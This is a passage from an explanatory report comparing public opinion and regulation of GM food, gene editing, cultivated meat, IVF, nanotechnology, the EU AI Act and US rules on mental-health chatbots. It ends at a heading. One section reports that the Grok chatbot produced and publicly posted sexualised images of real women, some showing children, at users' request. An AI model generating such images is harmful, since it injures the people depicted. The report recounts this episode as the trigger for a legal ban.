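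By October 2015, nineteen of the 28 member states had asked to opt out for some or all of their territory, according to Agence Europe's *Nineteen countries aim to ban EU-authorised GMOs* (2015). This had little effect on what farmers grew, because none of the five countries that grew modified maize was among the nineteen, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). The opt-outs also do not cover imports. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya, and EU law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

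The European rules were strict but roughly matched public opinion, so the strongest opposition came from trading partners, seed companies and plant scientists. The American rules were more lenient than most Americans wanted, at least on labels, and the opposition came from consumers.

### The American dispute over labels

By 2018, modified crops covered about half of American cropland, according to Neuroscience News' *Confronting ‘Yucky’ Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*. In a 2016 survey, 88% of Americans wanted labels on modified food (cited in Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*).

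Support for mandatory labels on genetically modified food shrank when people had to vote on a law. Californians narrowly rejected labels in a 2012 referendum, and voters in Washington, Oregon and Colorado also rejected them over the next two years. Opponents of the Californian measure, mostly food and seed companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as its supporters, and warned that labels would raise grocery bills. A poll that asks only whether people want labels leaves out the cost, and the survey by Lima and colleagues likewise asked whether people wanted AI regulated without mentioning the cost.

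State legislatures were more receptive. Maine and Connecticut passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones, which never happened. Vermont acted alone, and its Senate approved the law 28 to 2. From 1 July 2016, any food with more than 0.9% modified ingredients by weight needed a label, and manufacturers risked a fine of $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. A federal court refused a trade association's request to suspend the law.

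Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but separate packaging for a single state is expensive. In March 2016, General Mills, Kellogg's, PepsiCo and other large manufacturers announced that they would label their products nationwide. Vermont's rule shaped packaging across the country for a few months.

Congress then passed a law that required disclosure nationwide and immediately displaced the state rules. President Obama signed it 28 days after Vermont's law took effect, and companies had until January 2022 to comply. They gained a single standard, the less familiar word "bioengineered" and the option of disclosing through a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

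They also gained a narrow definition. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* explains that the law covers food that contains detectable modified genetic material. Refining usually removes that material, so much of the sugar and oil from modified crops did not need a label. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, reports that a judge ruled against the exemption for highly refined ingredients, so the Department of Agriculture must rewrite the standard by 2028. Preemption ended Vermont's law within a month, but Americans were still arguing about labels ten years later.

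### What happened to opposition in Vermont

Many companies and scientific organisations opposed mandatory labels, fearing that shoppers would read them as warnings. If a law works as a signal, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest, a compulsory label could increase distrust. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found the opposite.

They combined five rounds of telephone surveys in Vermont, three before labels appeared and two after, with online surveys of the rest of the country in the same months, for a total of 7,871 responses. Vermonters rated the use of modified organisms in food from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). People elsewhere rated how concerned they were that modified food was a health hazard, also from 1 to 5. A difference-in-differences calculation then subtracts the change elsewhere from the change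 in Vermont:

Effect = (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.281

Opposition in Vermont therefore fell by about 0.28 points, or about 7%, relative to concern in the rest of the country. Kolodinsky and Lusk's better-known figure of a 19% reduction comes from a version of the model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. That version gives an effect of −0.594, which they divided by 3.077, the predicted level of opposition after labels appeared. The usual method is to divide by the level expected without labels, 3.671, which gives 16%.

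The average for each round shows why the size of the effect is uncertain.

| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the country (concern) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The gap was widest just before labels appeared and almost vanished that autumn. By March 2017 it was back to roughly its 2014 level. Labels may have calmed people for a while, but a heated dispute that ended in summer 2016 could have produced the same pattern. Kolodinsky and Lusk think campaigning had little influence because Vermont held no referendum, but Adalja and colleagues describe state-sponsored information campaigns and grassroots activity while officials were drafting the detailed rules.

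Using different questions is another weakness, because news events could affect opposition to modified food and worry about its health effects differently. The calculation removes only constant differences between the two attitudes. The national brands' labels also appeared outside Vermont, which would make the measured effect too small if labels do reassure people.

Sales data support the cautious conclusion that labels did not increase opposition. Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereals in about 10,000 grocery stores from 2012 to 2017 and found that Vermont's mandatory labels had no detectable effect on demand. The political fight had a larger influence. Local online searches for the subject explained about a third of the adoption of new cereals with a voluntary "non-GMO" label. Shoppers who wanted to avoid modified ingredients had apparently already found a way to do so.

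Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give people a sense of control, though they did not test this. If they are right, a duty to tell customers that they are dealing with AI might hurt companies less than they fear. But a job applicant who learns that software will read an application may have no alternative, whereas a shopper can easily choose another cereal.

### Gene editing and the European court

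Gene editing, most often with a tool called CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen point and does not have to add genes from another species. EU law already counted plants with artificially induced mutations as genetically modified organisms, but exempted older methods with a long safety record. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, argued that newer methods should not be exempt, and a French court asked the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

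On 25 July 2018 the Court agreed with the union. A crop with one deliberate change needed full authorisation, while a crop with many random mutations caused by radiation remained exempt. Many plant scientists protested that the less predictable method now had the lighter rules. But the Court was interpreting a 2001 law and could not rewrite it to reflect later science.

The ruling was also difficult to enforce. A small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation, so an inspector testing imported grain may be unable to tell how breeders produced it. Enforcing a rule based on method therefore depends largely on what the producer declares. The AI Act's computing-power threshold for general-purpose models has a similar weakness, because outsiders cannot measure training computation by using the model.

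The EU took eight years to change the law. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a regulation that divides gene-edited plants into two categories. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified this. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms. The regulation does not cover farm animals or microorganisms.

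At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter the lenient category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Campaigners had long focused on these two traits, but a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) still accused lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector.

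From about mid-2028, the EU will require labels on bags of seed in the lenient category, but not on the food. It will therefore treat some gene-edited food much as the FDA has treated modified food since 1992, although Europeans have been more hostile to modified food than Americans. A dispute over labels like the American one seems likely if Europeans object to the method itself, but may never happen if they mainly objected to large seed companies and weedkillers.

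### Banning meat that hardly anyone could buy

Companies produce cultivated meat by growing animal cells in tanks. In June 2023 federal regulators allowed two Californian start-ups, Good Meat and Upside Foods, to sell cultivated chicken, and two expensive restaurants briefly served it (Fortune, 2024). Investors put more than $2.5 billion into the cultivated meat industry between 2021 and 2023, according to Flynn (2026) in *Sunday Edition*.

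Florida banned the manufacture and sale of cultivated meat in May 2024, making violations a misdemeanour. The governor's office said the ban would protect Florida's farmers (the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Florida Bans “Cultivated” Meat*). The governor, Ron DeSantis, also spoke of a "plan to force the world to eat meat grown in a petri dish" (Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*). By 2026 eight states had bans, five permanent and three temporary (Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026)). Mississippi also banned cultivated dairy products.

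Nebraska's 2025 law bans cultivated protein by defining it as "adulterated" food, which makes selling it a deceptive trade practice (CSG Midwest, *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest*, 2026). Food laws normally use that term for products that are contaminated or otherwise unfit to eat, but federal regulators had found no safety problem with the cultivated chicken they cleared.

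It is unclear whether the state bans on cultivated meat reflect public opinion. In a 2023 AP-NORC poll, about half of American adults said they were unlikely to try cultivated meat, but people can refuse to eat something without wanting to stop others from eating it. *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out* (Scott-Reid, 2025) describes ranchers who oppose the bans, even though the laws are meant to protect them. If most people are merely uninterested in cultivated meat, the federal classification may suit them, and the state laws may be stricter than they want.

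The bans on cultivated meat have been easy to enforce because almost nobody was selling it. When Florida banned it, the product had no regular customers and no established sellers with much to lose. Belgium, by contrast, tried to remove loot boxes from games that people already played and paid for, and mostly failed.

Upside challenged Florida's law in court with two main arguments, set out in the district court's order in *Upside v Simpson* (2025). It argued that the federal Poultry Products Inspection Act overrides the ban, and that the ban violates the Commerce Clause of the Constitution, which limits how far states may obstruct trade with one another.

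The Eleventh Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Florida, rejected the preemption argument on 23 March. The federal act stops states from adding their own requirements on a poultry producer's ingredients, premises, facilities or operations. The court held that a complete ban regulates none of these, so a state may prohibit Upside's product even though it may not dictate the ingredients. Judge Andrew Brasher compared Florida's ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026).

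The appeal concerned only whether to suspend the law while the case continued, so the decision is not final. DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) notes that the case now returns to the district court. The Commerce Clause argument may be stronger there, since the governor said he wanted to protect Florida's farmers, which could help Upside show that the law exists to shield them from competition. Cultivated meat companies have also sued Texas over its two-year ban.

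Vermont's labeling law and Florida's ban both restricted food that federal regulators considered safe. Congress overrode Vermont within a month because large manufacturers, with products in every supermarket, wanted a single national rule. The few start-ups that make cultivated meat have almost no customers and much less influence, and Congress has left the bans alone.

### Test-tube babies and fourteen days

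Some other technologies that seemed just as likely to cause lasting conflict did not. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, alarmed many people before it worked. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said it went against God's will. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed the method, partly because of doubts about its safety and ethics.

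Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. A Gallup poll soon afterwards found most Americans in favour of making the procedure available. Approval has lasted. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 70% of Americans considered access to IVF a good thing and 8% a bad thing. The two polls asked different questions, so they cannot show how much Brown's birth changed people's minds. The Catholic Church still opposes IVF on principle, but in most countries moral opposition no longer attracts enough people to influence the law.

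Laws on IVF that are much stricter than public opinion have met quick resistance. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics suspended treatment, fearing lawsuits over damaged embryos. Within three weeks, the state's conservative legislature gave clinics legal immunity, which removed most of the ruling's practical consequences but left the court's classification in place.

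Italy's strict law of 2004 lasted longer. It banned donated eggs and sperm and limited doctors to creating three embryos at a time. A referendum to relax it failed in 2005 because only about a quarter of voters took part. The low turnout was a poor guide to what affected couples would do. Thousands travelled to Spain, Switzerland and other countries for treatment. Opponents also challenged the law in court, and the Constitutional Court struck down its main restrictions between 2009 and 2014.

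Research on embryos was more controversial than IVF because it destroys them and the benefits go to other people. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider both. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian. Three members opposed all research on human embryos. The majority report of 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation.

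The committee chose that point because at about fifteen days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's layout. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argued that it was not yet a particular individual. Warnock accepted that a slightly different day would have been defensible. She valued a fixed number because anyone could understand it and an inspector could check it. The report said that people generally wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed".

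The argument over embryo research continued after the report. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have banned it, but opponents used parliamentary procedure to stop the bill becoming law. Scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the fourteen-day limit to their own laboratories. Researchers and patient groups campaigned, telling politicians that the work could help couples avoid passing on diseases such as cystic fibrosis. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence.

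The fourteen-day limit cannot fully explain the second vote, because other things had also changed since the first. The promised medical benefits had become more concrete, and MPs had heard five more years of argument. The limit was also easy to obey, because for decades nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Two research teams came close in 2016 and stopped because of the rule. Britain's regulator has since recommended extending the limit to 28 days. The next debate will show whether people accepted the limit for the reasons behind it or simply because it was familiar.

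Other countries reached different results from Britain's. Germany banned destructive embryo research in 1990. In the United States, Congress has barred federal funding for it since 1996, but privately funded researchers face no national limit, and presidents of different parties have repeatedly changed the funding rules for stem cells. Abortion divides American politics far more than British politics, which may explain the difference between the two countries better than the lack of an American Warnock committee.

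### Nanotechnology, the dispute that did not come

Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, such as the fine particles that make some sunscreens transparent. In the early 2000s many officials and scientists expected it to meet the same public opposition as modified food. Campaigners called for a moratorium in 2003, a bestselling novel featured swarms of killer nanorobots, and Prince Charles voiced concern. Governments paid for research on public attitudes, hoping to avoid the mistakes they had made with modified food.

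Little organised opposition followed. In a 2009 review of 22 surveys, Satterfield and colleagues found that about three times as many people thought the benefits of nanotechnology outweighed the risks as thought the reverse. But 44% were unsure, and more than half had heard nothing about it. Most people did not know that their sunscreen contained nanoparticles, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that they would have approved.

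American regulators handled nanotechnology much as they had modified food, applying existing laws to the products instead of writing special rules for the method. Lenient classification therefore does not cause a backlash by itself. The EU required the word "nano" in the ingredient lists of cosmetics from 2013, and sales did not collapse. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles, as a food additive after its scientists could no longer rule out genetic damage. Regulators could treat this as an ordinary safety question because no wider campaign had formed around it.

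### What differed between the cases

Four common explanations for why some technologies escape a backlash are that users can see a benefit, objectors can avoid the product, the law draws a line people understand, and the public takes part before officials decide. The table gives a rough judgment for each case.

| Case and outcome | Visible benefit to users | Could objectors avoid it? | Clear legal line | Early public deliberation |
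| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modified food, United States: long dispute over labels | Little, since farmers gained most | With difficulty | No | No |
| Modified food, EU: moratorium and opt-outs | Little | Mostly, through labels | Yes, but based on method | No |
| Cultivated meat: bans in eight states | Little so far | Easily | No | Little |
| IVF: opposition faded | A child | Easily | Varied by country | Little |
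| Embryo research, Britain: opponents lost the vote | Hope of preventing disease | Not applicable | Yes, fourteen days | Yes |
| Nanotechnology: little opposition | Modest | Rarely | No | Some |

As an explanation for public acceptance, visible benefit fits the evidence best. Parents could see what IVF offered, while the first modified crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. Nanotechnology is an exception, because it met little resistance even though it offered most people only small improvements.

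Letting people avoid a product does not seem to be enough to prevent a ban. Eight states banned cultivated meat even though nobody had to eat it. Avoidance matters more to people who object to consuming something themselves, as many opponents of modified food do, than to people who object to anyone making it.

The table also leaves out who stood to lose. Cultivated meat threatens livestock farmers, who have many allies in state legislatures. European farmers competed with American growers of modified crops, and organic producers gained customers from the dispute. Nanotechnology threatened no comparable industry, and infertile couples had no commercial rivals. This fits Roth's suspicion about competitors, and it would explain the nanotechnology case better than any column in the table. But six cases that people remember for their outcomes are too few to separate these explanations, and the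 list would not include a technology that nobody expected to be controversial.

Public deliberation has a mixed record. In 2009 and 2010, protesters disrupted official French meetings on nanotechnology, and the organisers cancelled some. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on modified crops called "GM Nation?", which included hundreds of meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they never wanted modified crops grown in Britain. These respondents had chosen to take part, but members of the public whom the organisers recruited as a check also became more doubtful as they learned more.

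Timing may explain part of the contrast with the Warnock committee, which began before embryo research was an industry and before ministers had taken a position. By 2003 companies had already applied to sell modified seed, and many participants in "GM Nation?" suspected the government had made up its mind. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of modified maize, with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

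## The European Union's AI Act in application

Companies usually decide for themselves which tier of the AI Act their product belongs to, and officials may check the answer later, whereas genetically modified crops need official approval before sale. Self-classification has barely begun, because lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The law that postponed them also banned AI tools that produce sexual images of real people, about six months after an outcry over such tools.

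### How a system gets its category

An AI system that is not prohibited can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. AI that is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Other AI is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and justice and elections.

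Article 6(3) lets a company take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, shown here with simple examples:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a single format.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a human judgment without proper review. It might flag a teacher whose marks have suddenly become harsher.
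- It prepares material for somebody else's assessment, for example by translating documents.

A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things like their reliability or performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants would therefore remain high-risk even if a manager made every final decision.

The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to explain these rules with practical examples. It published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to LexBlog, the Commission interprets the four conditions narrowly in the draft, and a company cannot avoid the high-risk tier just by requiring human involvement. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, expected the final version by the end of the year. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft that even the final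 guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who can check the company's answer

A company that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. Under Article 80, the national authority that polices products on the market can re-examine the classification if it has sufficient reason to doubt it. If the authority disagrees with the classification, it orders the company to comply. The company risks a fine if it does not comply in time or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

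A company that sincerely but wrongly claims the exemption may pay little for the mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs €300,000 and authorities catch one wrong exemption in ten. The company would then pay €30,000 on average, leaving aside any damage to its reputation. Fines change this calculation mainly when the authority can prove intent, which is hard when the legal terms are vague.

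The database gives outsiders one way to spot doubtful claims. The Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempted systems, but the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it and describes it as crucial for public accountability. Lawmakers did remove from the form the summary of the company's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. Database users will see which condition a company relies on but not why, although national authorities can still request the full assessment.

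### How well practitioners classify systems

In 2023 the German institute appliedAI assessed 106 business uses of AI under a draft of the Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% lower-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of one global company as they classified their own AI systems under the Act's final text. The employees used a web tool that turned the rules into a series of questions, checked by two legal experts, and offered definitions, examples and an expert's contact details.

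Researchers watched eleven employees use the tool through screen sharing. One was classifying software that looks for fights in live video from trains. Ten later completed a questionnaire, and half of those who answered the question about confidence said they had felt confident using the tool alone. Another 67 employees worked unobserved, and 21 of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other EU safety laws require an outside assessment, which can involve any of 20 laws.

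People also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong category.

Schnitzer and colleagues studied difficulty and confidence more than accuracy, so their results cannot show how often companies would choose the wrong tier. The participants also had more help than many small firms would have, and nothing to gain from a lenient answer. A company that must pay for compliance has a reason to resolve its doubts in its own favour. The exemption could therefore lead many companies to classify their systems too leniently, even with little deliberate cheating.

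### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments that it described as simplification.

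The practical case for delay was strong. Companies can show compliance by following European technical standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then. Several governments were also late to appoint authorities.

The Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when standards and other support became available, with final deadlines in case they never did. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which apply whether or not the standards are ready, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Mondaq (2026) reports that disagreement over product safety laws delayed the deal, which negotiators reached on 7 May. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

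| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses on the list | From 2 August 2026 | Once support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Once support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of exempted systems | Required | Abolished | Required, with a shorter form |
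| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments should encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level |
| Tools that make sexual images of real people | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The law also narrowed one category. AI that a product uses only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

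Products already on sale get a larger concession. If a company lawfully launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so how long this exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

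The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. But EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that they weakened the Act and would embolden industry lobbyists.

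### What citizens said about easing the rules

Before making its proposal, the Commission received 718 responses to three consultations, 513 to a later call for evidence and 106 from a panel of small companies. Anyone could answer the public consultations, so the responses do not represent the population. The Commission describes no representative survey in its account of its preparations.

In April 2025, researchers surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. According to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), people in all six countries opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, and they wanted regulation to prioritize protecting human rights over protecting innovation.

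This is weak evidence against the Omnibus. The survey took place seven months before the proposal, and a 16-month delay is much milder than leaving companies unrestricted. Respondents also favoured regulating only high-risk systems, as the Act largely does, whereas most people in the survey by Lima and colleagues wanted rules even for film recommendations. People may agree with the principle because they assume "high-risk" includes whatever worries them. AlgoSoc also reports that many respondents were ambivalent about how to regulate AI.

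If most people want specific rules for hiring software now, the delay temporarily leaves the law more permissive than the public wants. More than a hundred civil society organisations objected to the Omnibus in an open letter, but the dispute was about dates and paperwork, which few people follow.

### Sexual images and a new prohibition

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January, and the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online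 platforms.

The AI Act required labels on realistic fake images from August 2026 but did not ban tools that make sexual ones. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported a ban, argued that platform law mainly addressed how such images spread. The Commission's Omnibus proposal had not mentioned such images, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In March 2026, national governments and the European Parliament each added a ban on such tools to their negotiating positions.

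The final law covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant. The duties depend on a company's or user's role:

- **Specialised tools:** nobody may sell or offer a system intended to make this material.
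- **General image generators:** a company may not offer one if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- **Users:** organisations and professionals may not use any system to make this material, even one with good safeguards.

The ban does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are hidden, so it would probably not cover many of the bikini pictures that angered people in January. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate might be breaking criminal law, but the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the app.

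Lawmakers changed the category unusually fast. The EU took eight years to revise its rules on gene-edited plants after the 2018 court ruling, but only about six months to pass this ban. Supporters of the ban did not have to start a new procedure, because an amending law was already under negotiation with a deadline that nobody wanted to miss, and the Act's list of prohibited practices was an obvious place to add it.

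Public anger also had a clear target, because people could see the images, identify the victims and name the company responsible. Almost nobody would publicly defend using AI to undress people in images without their consent, and companies with general image generators could accept a duty to take reasonable precautions. Many governments already punished the sharing of intimate images without consent, so the law addressed a familiar wrong committed with a new tool. Lower error rates would not answer the objection, since a more convincing fake is worse for the victim.

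Members of the European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The vote doesn't show how many members supported the ban itself, because those who wanted it also had to accept the delay. The ban may even have made the delay easier to pass. EDRi complained that lawmakers had rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing the list of prohibited practices.

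### Emotion recognition and live face recognition

Bargaining had already produced some of the Act's other bans. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified some police and border uses of emotion recognition as high-risk but did not ban the technology. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban it in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. National governments resisted limits on their police, and in December 2023, after more than 30 hours of talks, the two sides agreed to ban it only in workplaces and education.

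The Act justifies its ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools partly by the unequal power of employers over workers and of schools over pupils. Asylum seekers have at least as little power when dealing with border guards, but the ban does not cover border control. Estimated harm alone therefore does not explain what the Act bans. The ban also has an exception for medical and safety uses, and it does not cover customers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a call centre may not analyse its employees' voices for anger, but it may analyse its customers' voices on the same call, which counts as a high-risk use.

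On live face recognition by police in public places, the Commission proposed a ban with exceptions, and Parliament voted to remove them all. The final Act lets governments allow it for three purposes:

- to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- to locate suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

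Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority to use live systems. In an emergency they can start without it, but must request it within 24 hours. Parliament also wanted much tighter restrictions on analysing recorded video, but had to accept high-risk status and some extra limits. In Kieslich and Lünich's experiment, Germans were no more supportive of banning live systems than of banning the analysis of recorded video, so public opinion seems to have had little influence on this distinction.

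In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned march. Critics argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether police compare faces during the event or afterwards. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not punish participants.

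### Enforcement by late 2026

The eight original bans have applied since February 2025, and the Act's rules on penalties since August 2025, which was also the deadline for governments to appoint their authorities. Spain had already created a specialised agency, and Italy gave the job to its digital and cybersecurity agencies in a law of September 2025. Other governments were slower, and the Omnibus gives their delays as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

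The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Omnibus also put it in charge of most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI within the largest online platforms, which would include Grok on X. The Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission estimated that its original plan for these and related tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed from other work.

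The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public overview of the law, mentions no formal cases or fines, but national authorities may have opened cases without publicizing them. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and fines, but it does not have to disclose every investigation it starts.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply, so no authority can have punished a company for breaking them, and no company has had to rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. Nobody knows how many companies will claim the exemption. The ban on sexual-image tools took effect only on 2 December 2026.

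Regulators have already used other laws to punish some of the practices that the AI Act now prohibits or restricts. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank about €650,000 for using AI to infer emotions from customers' calls. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face database from photographs it collected online, though Clearview has disputed the authority's power over it. Companies can therefore face penalties for such practices even when no case has been brought under the AI Act.

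The Commission has also set up an online tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which workers could use to report an employer who illegally analyses their emotions.

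## AI rules in the United States: federal restraint and state action

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies apply older laws to AI where those laws fit, and many uses fall into no special category. For example, the federal rules for chatbots that people turn to for emotional support depend largely on what the seller says the chatbot is for. States have written their own rules for some of the uncategorized uses and sued companies over others, while the Trump administration has tried to stop them from regulating AI.

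### Treatment or wellness

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency distinguishes the two, and the FDA gave its advisers further examples in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

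| What the software offers | How the FDA treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Music to "soothe and relax" and "manage stress" | Not a device |
| A record of sleep, work and exercise that "may help living well with anxiety" | A general wellness product |
| A daily coping technique for patients with a psychiatric diagnosis | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Help in treating an anxiety disorder | Outside the wellness policy, so the device rules apply |

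The FDA's wellness policy covers only low-risk products, and the agency does not intend to check whether they are devices. The agency also warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or works. None of the nine worked examples in the guidance is a chatbot.

The FDA told its advisers in November 2025 that tens of thousands of apps offered mental health monitoring or support, and that it had not reviewed most of the products on sale. It had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It acknowledged that users may not know which apps are medical devices and which are wellness products.

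This gives companies a reason to claim less for their products. A company that says its chatbot treats anxiety disorders may need a clinical trial, while one that sells the same chatbot for "stress" may need nothing. Officials can also consider a product's design and distribution, but a general-purpose chatbot is designed to talk about almost anything. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, from the research institute Data & Society, argues that such chatbots "regularly function as mental health tools" and that the way people use them complicates the idea of intended use.

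In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess medical devices that use generative AI. No device then on the market used the technology in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. Business groups want any new rules to be light where risk is low. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. The Chamber also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

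### Illinois bans AI therapy

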